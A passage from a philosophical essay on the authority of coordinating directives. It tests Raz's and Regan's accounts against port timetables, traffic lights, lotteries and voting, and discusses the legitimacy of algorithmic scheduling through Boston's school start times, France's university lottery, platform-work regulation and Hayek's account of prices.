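Regan leaves coordination mostly to the footnotes of his 1990 essay. His argument there starts from the difference between an intrinsic reason, which is a fact that matters in itself, and an indicative reason, which is evidence of other facts that matter. Smoke from a neighbour's window is an indicative reason to call the fire brigade, because it is evidence of a fire. Regan thinks that most authoritative directives are indicative reasons. A rule against mixing two medicines is evidence that the mixture is harmful, and the harm is the intrinsic reason not to mix them.

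Regan admits that a coordinating directive may be more than evidence. Before the timetable came out, the driver had no reason to arrive at four in particular, so there was nothing for it to be evidence of. He argues that publishing the timetable makes four o'clock stand out as her hour. She and the other drivers then expect one another to keep to the published hours, and those expectations, together with her wish to avoid a queue, give her a reason to arrive at four. The timetable would have given her no such reason if nobody else had read it, and a rumour that produced the same expectations would have given her the reason without any directive. Regan concludes that the directive gets its importance from its causal connection with facts about salience and is not an intrinsic reason.

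Regan also finds a mismatch within Raz's theory. The normal justification thesis presents authority as a way of helping people do what other reasons already require, so he finds it odd to add that the authority's directives are facts that matter in themselves.

Regan thinks that Raz virtually admitted that a coordinating scheme gives people no intrinsic reason to follow it, because he accepted that they may ignore a scheme that has not caught on. An intrinsic reason would presumably remain if the scheme failed, even if other reasons outweighed it. For example, if you promise to meet a friend and then learn that she will be late, you still have some reason to go.

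An example in Raz's *The Obligation to Obey* (1985) seems to point the other way. Raz imagines a stretch of countryside where everyone has barbecues. The damage is so bad that one more barbecue makes no difference, so he has no reason to refrain. Then the government bans barbecues except at a few designated sites. Raz says he has an obligation to obey because the ban might reverse the trend, and he explains the authority of such laws by the government's ability to "best arrange matters". Here the directive appears to bind people before many others have complied.

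But the obligation Raz describes depends on that "might". If the government had printed the ban in a language that no visitor could read, it could not have reversed the trend, and visitors would not have had the reason Raz gives for obeying it. Regan can therefore say that the ban makes other people more likely to stop, and that this likelihood, together with the value of the countryside, gives each visitor a reason to stop. Raz could answer that a reason can depend on background facts and still be a real one. A banknote buys bread only because shopkeepers expect others to accept it, yet the customer does pay with the note. This answer lets Raz call the directive a reason, but it doesn't show that the directive matters apart from people's expectations.

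### Two schedulers at one port

Suppose the port authority and a hauliers' association each publish a timetable every evening that pairs every lorry with an unloading crew at a particular hour. A lorry that arrives when its crew isn't there goes home still loaded. A driver who meets her crew saves three hours under the port authority's timetable and two under the association's.

Let *p* be the share of crews that follow the port authority, and suppose the rest follow the association. A driver who follows the port authority saves 3*p* hours on average, and a driver who follows the association saves 2(1 − *p*). The first figure is larger only when *p* is above 0.4, so a driver does better with the association's worse timetable when fewer than four crews in ten use the port authority's. If no crew uses the port authority's timetable, she saves nothing by following it, even if a statute gives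 the port authority the power to run the gate.

Raz and Regan would agree about what she should do. The association's timetable passes Raz's comparison, but the port authority's fails it and is the sort of scheme that Raz said people may ignore.

Suppose a fault in the association's server one night makes every slot in its timetable an hour late. The crews plan their day by the faulty timetable. The driver should follow it too, although nobody at the association meant to issue it. If a clerk phones her at dawn with the right time but has reached nobody else, she should ignore the correction, even though it is the association's real instruction, because what she has reason to do depends on what the crews do.

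Morrison's *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* defines a sovereign in much the same way, as the source of signals with which a population has become effectively locked. By analogy, the association's server, not the port authority, would be sovereign at the gate. But Morrison is writing about states, whose laws he thinks are commands backed by force.

The claim that drivers have reason to use whichever timetable others use is incomplete. On the first night, neither timetable has any users. Each driver wants to use the one the others will use, but a large firm whose choice will influence the rest also has to consider which timetable should become the standard. Salience doesn't settle that, because the firm's own choice will make one timetable stand out.

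A crowd can also settle on something bad. Crowe (2019) argues that law has no general moral force, but that its salience makes it a guide to action. He holds that people have reason to follow salient social norms on the condition that these are reasonable ways of pursuing their community's common good. If the association's timetable kept small firms out of the port, a driver for a large firm might still save two hours by following it, but on Crowe's view she would lack the further reason that comes from taking part in a reasonable common practice.

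### Quigley's case for requiring expertise

Green and Regan doubt that solving a coordination problem creates a duty. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that solving one is not enough to satisfy Raz's own theory. On his reading of Raz, people should defer to a state only if deferring is also justified in much the same way as deferring to an expert.

Quigley thinks that a tyranny lacks authority even when it succeeds in coordinating people. It may do so through harsh punishment, with some results that are better than having no government, or without force, if its ideology persuades citizens to cooperate freely in its evil ends. He also denies that coordination requires authority, since a gang's power to punish can be enough to keep some common practices going. People in a violent and lawless place may have a strong reason to obey someone who looks capable of imposing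 order, but he thinks that their own reasons, plus an estimate of what others will do, explain this, which is close to Regan's view.

Quigley's other argument relies on the fact that Raz's test applies to each person separately. Expertise explains why it should, since a pharmacologist has less need than other people to defer to the law about which drugs are safe. But Quigley says the state's powers of coordination benefit everyone, so if they justified much of its authority, Raz's theory would be far simpler and closer to that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who based sovereignty on the need for order. He concludes that a state needs both abilities, because it would be only a theoretical authority if it couldn't coordinate people and "a blunt coercive instrument" if it lacked expertise.

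If this is right, a scheduler that is no better than the drivers at judging what they have reason to do has no authority over them, however much it shortens the queue. Its traffic forecasts might count as a kind of expertise, but only about the gate. Quigley writes about states and doesn't discuss how much a coordinator with such a narrow job would need to know.

The argument from tyranny shows that coordination alone is not enough for authority, but a tyrant who hires excellent engineers also has expertise and is still a tyrant. Quigley himself notes that a regime whose citizens cooperate in evil fails Raz's test, because the test concerns the reasons people really have. Raz's theory therefore excludes such regimes without requiring expertise. A port scheduler that shortens drivers' waits without harming anyone serves reasons they do have. People in a dictatorship also have good reason to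 drive on the side of the road the dictator picked, whether or not he had the right to pick it, but this gives him no authority over what they read.

The claim that everyone benefits alike is more plausible for a legal system as a whole than for a single coordinator. Suppose lorries arriving by day wait 90 minutes and lorries arriving at night wait 10. A timetable that spreads arrivals evenly makes everyone wait 30 minutes. The day drivers gain an hour and the night drivers lose 20 minutes, so the scheduler might have authority over the first group and none over the second, even if neither group includes an expert. Raz used the barbecue ban, alongside safety regulations written by experts, to illustrate an obligation whose extent varies in this way.

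### Reliance and speed

The premise that drivers must treat their slots as settled rests, as Quigley also mentions, on their need to rely on one another. Suppose that forty lorries have to cross a narrow causeway in a fixed order, and that one lorry out of place blocks the rest. If each driver has an independent one in twenty chance each day of finding a private reason good enough to ignore her place, all forty keep to the order on only about 13 days in 100. If they set such reasons aside except in emergencies, and the chance falls to one in a thousand, they all keep to it on about 96 days in 100. An order that each driver reconsiders every morning is therefore nearly useless on that causeway, though a port gate with spare capacity could absorb a few deviations.

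Defenders of the salience account can reply that a driver only needs the others to keep to their slots, whether from duty or from fear of a fine. Quigley suggests replacing Raz's exclusionary reasons with a habit of obeying legitimate law, a trained disposition to comply automatically until something prompts people to stop and think. A driver with this habit doesn't reconsider her slot every morning, so others can count on her. This is a strong reply about behaviour, but Quigley admits that he is unsure whether it still counts as a theory of authority, which he regards as partly a matter of taste.

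Some plans also change too quickly for any convention to form. A grid controller may send power stations new instructions every few minutes, so no pattern of output lasts long enough to become a habit. The station operators can only make a habit of following the controller. It then seems incomplete to explain each operator's reasons for complying by what the others are expected to do, because the others are also waiting for the controller's instructions.

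Regan could still describe each instruction as a cause of new expectations. A lorry that breaks down across the port gate also changes what every driver has reason to do, and it has no authority over anyone. But the controller's followers look to the controller to find out what to do and rely on one another to obey, which drivers don't do with a broken-down lorry. This makes the controller much more like a practical authority than a clock or a breakdown is, though the resemblance alone doesn't create a duty.

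### A red light on an empty road

Under both accounts, a driver should do the same thing as long as other people are relying on her. The accounts differ when nobody else is on the road. Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), describes a driver who stops and waits at a red light on a deserted boulevard at two in the morning, on a clear night. Raz and Regan had both used the same example.

Hurd asks why the driver doesn't treat the red light as a bad piece of advice or a bad request. Advice would only inform her, and a request would give her one more reason to weigh against the others. The light seems to work as a command, which is supposed to pre-empt that weighing. This would explain why many drivers feel guilty if they go through it. Since Hurd doubts that practical authority makes sense, she doesn't take the guilt as proof of a duty.

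If a coordinator only makes one option stand out, a driver alone at a red light has no reason to wait beyond the risk of a fine. Stopping at red is useful because other drivers expect it, and here there are none. Raz argues in his 1985 article that people have a further reason to obey the law even where it lacks authority, because conspicuous disobedience encourages others to take the law into their own hands. That reason doesn't apply either if nobody sees her run the light.

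Raz has more trouble with the example. In 2006 he wrote that legitimate authorities make mistakes and that people should conform with their directives even then. In *The Morality of Freedom*, however, he had suspended judgment about clear mistakes, and he later suggested that the open question was whether they fall outside an authority's jurisdiction. Regan objected that even a clear mistake doesn't normally fall outside it. A junction is the sort of place where traffic lights usually do better than individual drivers, and Regan argued that if a directive is ever a reason in itself, it should be one in a case like this. So Raz has to accept that the driver should wait for no purpose, or find another explanation of why she may go.

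His best reply would probably compare policies over many nights. Suppose each red light delays a driver by a minute, and drivers who decide for themselves miss an unlit cyclist once in 100,000 times. Suppose also that each resulting crash does as much harm as 2,000 hours of waiting. Each time a driver decides for herself, she then saves 60 seconds but causes average harm equal to 72 seconds of waiting. She does better by always stopping, even though 99,999 of her 100,000 stops achieve nothing. If she misses a cyclist only once in 200,000 times, the average harm falls to 36 seconds and she does better by using her own judgment.

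This reply defends stopping, but it no longer depends on coordination. The driver stops because her judgment about empty roads is unreliable. This brings back a form of the argument from better judgment, even though a light on a timer has no judgment.

Quigley uses a different example to argue that people need not be experts to spot such errors. During a pandemic, a government reasonably divides its territory into districts and forbids travel between them. A woman lives at the edge of one district, and someone she loves is ill and without proper care a few streets away in the next. She is no expert on epidemics, but she can see that the boundary, which had to go somewhere, does no good at that spot. Quigley thinks she should go. He calls her position accidental expertise, and argues that nobody can list such cases in advance. If she has to work out whether the rule binds her this time, she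 is doing the deliberation that an exclusionary reason was supposed to spare her.

The driver at the empty junction may be an accidental expert too. With Quigley's habit of obedience, she would stop without thinking, notice that nothing was coming, and perhaps then go. How much she can trust her eyes depends on the kind of light. A light on a timer turns red whether or not there is any traffic. A light controlled by cameras would normally turn green for her on an empty road, so a red light is some evidence that an ambulance is approaching out of sight. That gives her a reason to wait even if she has no duty to obey. The lorry driver who reaches the port an hour early and finds the gate clear faces the same problem. If the scheduler has left the hour unused, she can drive in without harming anyone, but it may have kept the gate clear for a tanker she can't see.

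## The case that choosing among solutions needs a public mandate

A notice naming either time for Ana and Ben's two-person job passes Raz's comparison, so the comparison doesn't determine which time the notice should name. Suppose a foreman always names the morning because he likes to finish early. Ben does better by turning up in the morning than by guessing, but he always gets 1 while Ana gets 3.

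An expert could defend the morning as the better time, perhaps because of the light, but a foreman who claims no better judgment can say only that the job needs some agreed time. Ben can accept that and still ask why it should be Ana's. Several philosophers think the foreman can answer him only with a mandate, meaning permission that the people affected give through a process in which they all have a say. Others think a sufficiently fair method of choosing would be enough.

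### Coins and turns

The foreman could toss a coin each time. Ana and Ben then average ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 each, and neither can complain that he favoured the other. A lottery seems fair when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, but claims are often unequal. Suppose Ben cares for his father in the mornings, so a morning meeting is worth only 0.2 to him. The coin now gives him an average of 1.6 and Ana 2. A foreman who added up the payoffs would name the evening, which is worth 4 in total, while the morning is worth 3.2. If he tosses the coin anyway, he is deciding that Ben's duty to his father shouldn't affect the choice.

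The foreman also chooses the times that the coin toss decides between. If meeting at noon would be worth 2.5 to each of them, both would prefer noon to the toss. If noon would be worth 1.8, the toss is better on average, but someone who needs to avoid a bad result might still prefer noon. If the foreman never mentions noon, he has narrowed the possible outcomes before he tosses the coin.

If the job recurs, they can take turns, which gives each of them exactly 20 over ten jobs. Tossing a coin each time also gives each an average of 20, but there is about a one in nine chance that one of them gets their favourite time on eight or more of the ten days. Taking turns removes that risk, but only if the job recurs often enough and turns at different times of year are worth about the same. Hauliers can take turns using a port's four o'clock slots, but applicants can't take turns with a place at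 medical school.

Ben also needs to be able to see that the toss was fair. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that wants 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. A stranger then tells you to pick up some rubbish you didn't drop, and she has no way to show that she is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority, because part of having authority over you is that you can know about it. A lottery inside a port's scheduling software would have a similar defect if only the port could check the draw.

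A lottery can be better than a biased judge. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, quotes the philosopher David Estlund as saying that a person could "easily" be dumber than a coin flip. People with systematically racist or sexist views, for example, can get questions about race or sex wrong nearly every time. A scheduler that has learned from old records to send small hauliers at night can be wrong in the same systematic way. Drawing lots for the night slots would be fairer to those hauliers than following the model, even if the model forecasts traffic very well.

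### Having a say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "the circumstances of politics" for situations in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he compares these situations with games like Ana and Ben's. He thinks that majority voting respects people who disagree because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight. A coin toss gives their opinions no weight, so if Ana became convinced that the evening was better for both of them, her vote would change but the odds of a toss would not.

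Voting can't help Ana and Ben, who would tie, and in a larger group it can leave the same people losing every time. Suppose 100 people have to meet together once a month, 90 of them prefer the morning and 10 the evening, and the payoffs are 3 for those who get their preference and 1 for the rest. A monthly vote gives the ninety 3 each and the ten 1 each, every month. A monthly coin toss gives everybody an average of 2. If the group meets in the evening one month in ten, the ninety average 2.8 and the ten average 1.2. Each vote gives weight to everyone's opinion, but the ten may reasonably prefer the coin. The group could vote to take turns, but the ninety would have to agree.

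Thomas Christiano, who adapted the case of George and the weapons factory, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society should advance its members' interests equally and do so in a way they can see. People tend to understand their own interests better than other people's, and they disagree about what equality requires. If a few of them settle matters for everyone, the rest can see that their judgment counts for less, even if the few mean well. Christiano concludes that an equal say in collective decisions is the one form of equal treatment that people can recognise despite their disagreements. On this view, publishing the port's waiting times would help the small hauliers, but it would not be enough if the port alone decided what counted as a fair spread.

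In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003), Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's normal justification thesis bases authority on how well people do by following a directive, when the legitimacy of a government also depends on how it makes its decisions. Suppose two ports have identical timetables, but the hauliers at the first voted for theirs after a month of argument, while the owner of the second imposed the timetable. Drivers wait equally long at both, so Raz's test seems to give both schedulers the same authority. Many people would say that the drivers at the second port have a complaint that the drivers at the first don't.

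In a passage that Rondel quotes, Raz treated democracy as an authority like any other, legitimate only if it tends to decide soundly. He also doubted that counting votes tracks reasons. A person may vote to abolish the death penalty because it is wrong, but the system counts her vote because she cast it. Rondel replies that democracy often fails to deliver sound decisions and that its authority rests partly on the moral quality of its procedures, which Raz's theory can't accommodate. But Rondel mainly criticizes the link between authority and expertise. He likens Raz's view to Plato's case for rule by those who know best, and he sets coordination problems aside in half a sentence.

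A defender of Raz could use coordination to answer Rondel and Hershovitz. Ben has reasons to get the job done and arguably also to live with his colleagues on equal terms. If the second reason applies to him already, it belongs in the comparison. A foreman who always names the morning serves the first reason but neglects the second, so he may have less authority over Ben than a foreman who tosses a coin. This answer keeps Raz's test but makes it much harder to apply, because measuring queues can't establish a scheduler's authority if it also matters whether drivers had an equal say. Hershovitz would probably add that the defender has conceded his point, since the test now depends on how decisions are made.

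In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Daniel Viehoff argues that people who want to live as equals have reason not to let one person's greater power determine what they do together. Two friends planning a holiday could let the more stubborn one win, but that would harm their friendship. If they follow a procedure that gives them equal power, they can act together without either being subject to the other, so each has reason to accept results they dislike. The argument suits coordinators because it begins with people who need to act together and doesn't assume that the procedure finds the best answer. A fair coin might meet its requirements as well as a vote does, at least when the friends have agreed on what the coin should decide.

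### Control without commands

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) studies what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people now communicate, trade and work with one another. He defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He thinks any such power needs justifying, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, puts them in a hierarchy and takes away their joint control over their lives.

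Lazar argues that good results alone do not justify power. Power must serve the right ends, and those who hold it must use it in the right way and have the right to hold it. He calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions. Using power in the right way includes following public rules consistently and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The right to govern, in his view, must come from the community through democratic procedures. For example, Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar says it lacks the authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally.

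The port scheduler can fail any of these demands separately. It fails the first if it serves only the terminal's owner, and the second if a driver can't find out why she always gets the 4 a.m. slot. It could publish its rules, hear appeals and share the good slots evenly, and still fail the third because only the port chose what "evenly" means. A small firm that wants slots in proportion to its number of lorries and a large one that wants them in proportion to containers shipped both have reasonable arguments. If each firm has 10 lorries, but the small firm's carry one container each and the large firm's carry two, the first rule gives each firm 15 of 30 slots, while the second gives the small firm 10 and the large firm 20.

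Lazar argues that settling disputes like this unilaterally affronts equality, because it treats some people's moral judgment as better than other people's. The argument has less force when nobody disagrees. If drivers didn't care which side of the road they used, a machine that picked the left would hardly be treating anyone's judgment as better than theirs. Lazar also accepts that his demands can be very permissive when little is at stake, so an office doesn't need a vote to install software that books its meeting rooms. His examples of high-stakes power include automated decisions about bail, welfare and credit.

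He also describes a form of control that Raz's theory barely touches, because it needs no directives. Suppose the port installs a barrier that opens only for lorries with a booking. If the driver arrives at the wrong time, she can't get in. The port hasn't given her a reason to comply, since she has nothing to decide. Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance. It includes removing unwanted options by design, choosing which options to create, and steering people with prompts that adapt to their behaviour. He imagines a world called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time in systems that make it impossible to break the rules, so the question of whether they have a duty to obey never comes up. He thinks someone should obviously still ask who gave the designers the right to choose the rules.

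Lazar concludes that the right to govern goes with a duty not to interfere with the governing power, and that obedience matters only where disobedience is possible. He also thinks that pre-emption removes useful side effects of ordinary law. People have to know a law to follow it, so they can criticise it, and they can break it publicly in protest. Under the old port queue, a driver could turn up at the wrong time with a placard. She could still bring the placard to the automatic barrier, but she couldn't show that the port runs well when drivers ignore its slots.

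Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees with Lazar that designing these systems is a form of governing but disputes the contrast with law. She points out that law often works by leaving options out. Women in the United States could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and in the 1880s the doctrine of coverture still kept married women from holding property by treating a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. These women could not get credit or legal ownership by disobeying the law. Jørgensen distinguishes options that exist only because a social practice creates them, such as marrying or scoring a touchdown, from general ones such as speech, which people can use in ways nobody planned. Governments and platforms can both make the first kind impossible by leaving it out, but both struggle to stop the second. When protesters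 in Russia, Hong Kong and China held up blank sheets of paper, people understood them, and others used similar tricks online to get past filters.

A shift is an option of the first kind in Jørgensen's distinction. A nurse can't work a Tuesday night shift that isn't on the rota, and it makes little difference to her whether a manager or a program left it out. This weakens the idea that algorithms have created a wholly new problem, but it also means that the demand for justification applies to paper rotas and old customs.

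Jørgensen also objects that Lazar starts by asking what gives someone the right to govern. She would first ask what opportunities the governed must have to avoid oppression, and she thinks their rights limit even a ruler with a mandate. She takes up the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea that residents have a right both to use a city's spaces and to change them, and suggests that people have a similar right in their digital lives. Among the hundred people who vote on a meeting time, the ten who lose every month would then have a valid complaint even though the vote is fair.

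### Whether a machine can lack a mandate

These arguments suppose that standards meant for governments apply to machines. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asked whether public decision-making loses moral or political legitimacy as it relies more on algorithms. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues mainly against Danaher's claim that rule by algorithm is illegitimate because it is opaque. Volkov accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but says this is because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms, however, do not seem to be bound by such rights and obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for judging human rulers do not apply to algorithmic ones with quite the same force. He doesn't infer that rule by algorithm is legitimate, and he calls for new arguments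 against it.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) starts from a similar premise but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that some decisions are legitimate only if whoever makes them can bear responsibility for them, which algorithms can't do. It limits this claim to decisions involving fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance. For most other decisions, it holds that designers and regulators can reconcile technical systems with legitimate authority. Assigning a port slot would normally be one of these, since a driver who gets a bad slot loses an evening and the port can make up for it the next week.

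Volkov's doubt is strongest when nobody is responsible for the machine. But people own the port's scheduler, set its objective and decide whether to publish its results, and they are bound by obligations that don't apply to the scheduler. Lazar thinks that an algorithm's power is usually the power of those who design or deploy it, but he adds that the more advanced systems also make decisions that their makers neither foresee nor control. In a footnote on Pre-Emptopolis, he says that people would still have to ask whether the algorithms had the right to govern if all the designers were dead. Volkov could agree that they should ask, but say that to answer no they need a better reason than the one they would give for denying a king that right.

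### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston's public schools used a computer to choose among sets of school opening times that would all have worked. A school bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. Suppose three schools need 20 buses each. If all three open at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses, but if they open an hour apart, it needs only 20. There are six ways to assign the three opening times, all costing about the same, and each requires the children at one school to get up earlier than the others.

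Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already rerouted the district's buses that year, which they say removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year. Their program for start times weighed bus costs along with other aims. Medical evidence suggests that early starts harm teenagers, who tend to fall asleep late, so the district wanted high schools to open later. It also wanted fewer young children to go home in the dark.

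In December 2017, the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the new policy, and the district then published a start time for every school. According to the district, the share of high-school students starting after eight o'clock would have risen from 27 to 94 per cent. More than four in five schools were to change their hours, and some primary schools were to open at 7:15 and send pupils home in the early afternoon.

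Parents of younger children protested at once. Many would have had to find and pay for several more hours of care each day, and those with fixed shifts couldn't leave work earlier. Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, objected that low-income families and families of colour would suffer most. Before the end of the month, the superintendent withdrew the timetable. Kade Crockford, of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the *Boston Globe* that people shouldn't blame an algorithm for doing what officials had set it to do.

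The 2023 paper *Algorithmic Pluralism* distinguishes an algorithm's mathematical legitimacy, its accuracy on a particular formulation of a problem, from its social legitimacy, which depends on the reasons for choosing that formulation. The protesters mostly disputed the program's social legitimacy, and few claimed that it had miscounted buses. They objected to how it traded a teenager's sleep against a six-year-old's early start and a parent's wages, trade-offs that came from the district's priorities.

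Boston's plan had a public mandate of a sort, since a public committee had voted for its priorities. But a vote for later high school start times is not obviously a vote for a 7:15 start at a particular primary school, and families saw what the priorities meant for them only after the vote. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" for the belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully, and warns that good performance doesn't guarantee it. He recommends setting rules in institutions that people already accept, explaining them in familiar terms and offering a credible way to challenge them. Boston arguably did the first, but the explanation and the chance to challenge the plan came too late. Abiri's sense of legitimacy concerns what people believe, however, and the parents could have been wrong about whether the power was exercised rightfully.

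There is also a case for the plan, because withdrawing it left in place the old timetable, which had losers too. Under that timetable, nearly three-quarters of high-school students started at eight or earlier. Families had got used to these hours, and those who were content with them had no reason to hold a meeting. If a new arrangement needs a mandate and an old one doesn't, people who do badly under the old one are at a disadvantage. Christiano's and Jørgensen's arguments give no special protection to old arrangements, so the district would have needed to put both timetables before the public, with the winners and losers under each.

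Neither a lottery nor a rotation would have solved this. Drawing lots among all the schools for the early slot would have ignored the evidence about teenagers' sleep, and rotating the slot would have made families rearrange their childcare every year.

### France's lottery for university places

France did use a lottery. Until 2017, school-leavers applied for higher education through a national website called Admission Post-Bac (APB). Applicants ranked the courses they wanted, and the system matched them to places, trying to avoid cases in which an applicant and a course would both have preferred each other to the matches they got. Allocating places is partly a coordination problem, since a student who holds five offers keeps four places from other people, and partly a shortage of places.

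Most ordinary university courses could not select applicants by their marks, because French law gave anyone who passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving examination, the right to go to university. When too many people applied to a course, APB gave priority by home district and by how highly each applicant had ranked the course, then drew lots among those still tied. The draw affected popular subjects such as sports science, psychology and law. Because rankings affected priority, a student who put psychology second could lose a place to someone who had put it first, so she had a reason to rank courses by her guess at her chances instead of by her real preferences.

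With 500 equally placed applicants for 300 places, a draw gives each a 60 per cent chance and, like any other rule, leaves 200 without a place. Students who had worked hard for years complained that their work had counted for nothing. Droits des lycéens, an association for school students, campaigned for the publication of the source code. In 2017, the French data protection authority gave the ministry formal notice to stop relying solely on an algorithm for such decisions. That December, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the ministerial circular that had provided for the lottery.

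The objectors disagreed about what was wrong. Some thought that good students had a better claim to a place, so a lottery treated unequal claims as equal. Others defended everybody's right to enrol and blamed the government for providing too few places. A lottery is a good way to decide who should get a place only if people accept that the applicants' claims are equal, and in France people disputed that. Choosing to draw lots was therefore a value judgment too, although using a computer made it look like a technical decision.

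In 2018 the government replaced APB with Parcoursup under a new university admissions law. Applicants no longer rank their choices, and oversubscribed courses rank applicants based on their school records and other materials. Parliament had at least debated this system, but it relies on universities' judgment about who deserves a place or is likely to succeed. Many universities used their own formulas to produce a first ranking and didn't have to disclose them. Rejected applicants often couldn't tell why they were so far down the list, whereas those who lost the 2017 draw for sports science had known the reason. A students' union challenged this secrecy, and in 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews the constitutionality of laws, held that once admissions are over, universities must publish the criteria they used.

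### Shifts and deliveries

Employers had the power to assign shifts long before they had software to do it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that powers the law has already legitimated, such as a company's power to hire and fire, need no new mandate when the company automates them. A new mandate is needed when automation creates a new relationship of power, either by giving new people a say or by changing the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used in pretrial detention decisions. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence that previously only the state had over those decisions.

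The same thing can happen in a warehouse. A manager who draws up the rota has whatever right to do so her workers' contracts and labour law give her. If she buys a scheduler and keeps its default settings, an engineer at the software firm has helped decide who works on Sundays, though neither the workers nor the law gave him that authority. She could regain that power by changing the settings, provided she understood them.

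Stone and Mittelstadt's 2024 preprint found that automated decision systems often fall short of the standard of consent, because people don't understand the systems and can't easily avoid them. At work, consent looks like the natural basis for a mandate because employees sign contracts, but a courier who taps "accept" on new terms at the start of a shift because her rent is due gives those terms weak support. The published version, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), is somewhat more favourable. It allows that consent can legitimate some of these systems, as can public reason, the idea that power needs justifications which people with different outlooks could accept. It still finds democratic authorisation more promising and more widely applicable.

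The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates automated scheduling by companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as those for food delivery and ride-hailing. It generally does not cover an ordinary warehouse that uses scheduling software. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about any automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about their assignments, pay and working time, including the main parameters those systems take into account. They must also evaluate the effects of these decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

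A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, and for a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. The platform must also consult employees' representatives before it introduces such a system or changes it substantially. The directive also requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

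Suppose 30 couriers want to work on Friday evening and a platform needs 20. Its software ranks them by customer ratings. Under the directive, a courier who never gets a Friday can learn that ratings count, and if the platform changes the formula substantially, her representatives can argue for giving each courier two Fridays in three. This meets much of Lazar's demand for proper procedure but does little to meet his demand for proper authority, because the platform can hear the argument and keep the ratings. The directive doesn't require a vote or a fair rotation, although workers with a strong union might bargain for either.

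Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until then, a courier's rights depend on her own country's laws, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Spain acted before the directive existed. Since 2021, it has presumed that delivery riders for platforms are employees, and it has required companies in general to tell works councils about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. A Spanish warehouse worker whose workplace has a council can find out through it why the rota gives her Sundays, but the company still decides how much weight to give Sunday work.

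## The case that prices coordinate without anyone in authority

A warehouse could fill its Sunday shifts without a rota. Suppose it needs four of its ten workers, and the manager raises the Sunday bonus by £5 at a time until four people volunteer. Two volunteer at £10, a third at £20 and a fourth at £25, and she pays all four £25. Of the six who stay at home, one sings in a choir and another has a sick mother, but the manager doesn't have to find this out or decide whose reason is better. Because every worker is free to refuse, no one seems to need the right to assign the shifts.

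### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), gives the classic argument for leaving such matters to prices. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Scientists and engineers have some of it, but much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A central planner can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter, and the facts keep changing. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot have to decide. But they also have to fit their plans to everyone else's, which they can't do with local knowledge alone.

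Prices give people a very short summary of the information they lack. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, and the price rises from £20 to £24 a kilo. A manufacturer whose substitute costs the equivalent of £22 now switches, while one whose substitute costs £30 keeps buying tin. Neither needs to know why the price rose. Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people use less of a scarce material "without an order being issued" and with hardly any of them knowing the cause.

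The port scheduler can work only if somebody gives it the drivers' data and lets it choose a timetable, whereas in Hayek's market nobody holds all the data or chooses the overall pattern. A manufacturer can weigh a rise in the price of tin against everything else he knows, so the rise gives him no pre-emptive reason. Regan's claim that coordinating directives work only by changing people's circumstances is therefore much easier to accept for prices than for timetables. On this view, a market needs no authority because prices change people's circumstances without commanding them.

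### An auction for one slot

Suppose the port has one unloading slot left before a holiday. It is worth £90 to Alder, £70 to Birch and £40 to Cedar, three hauliers who each know only their own figure. The port's software collects sealed bids, gives the slot to the highest bidder and charges the winner the second-highest bid. Economists call this a second-price auction, and William Vickrey published the classic analysis of it in 1961.

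Each haulier does best by bidding exactly what the slot is worth to it. Alder's bid affects whether it wins, but its rivals' bids determine what it pays. The table shows what Alder gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Alder's bid | Highest rival bid is £70 | Highest rival bid is £100 |
|---|---|---|
| **£60** | Loses the slot: £0 | Loses the slot: £0 |
| **£90** | Wins and pays £70: gains £20 | Loses the slot: £0 |
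| **£110** | Wins and pays £70: gains £20 | Wins and pays £100: loses £10 |

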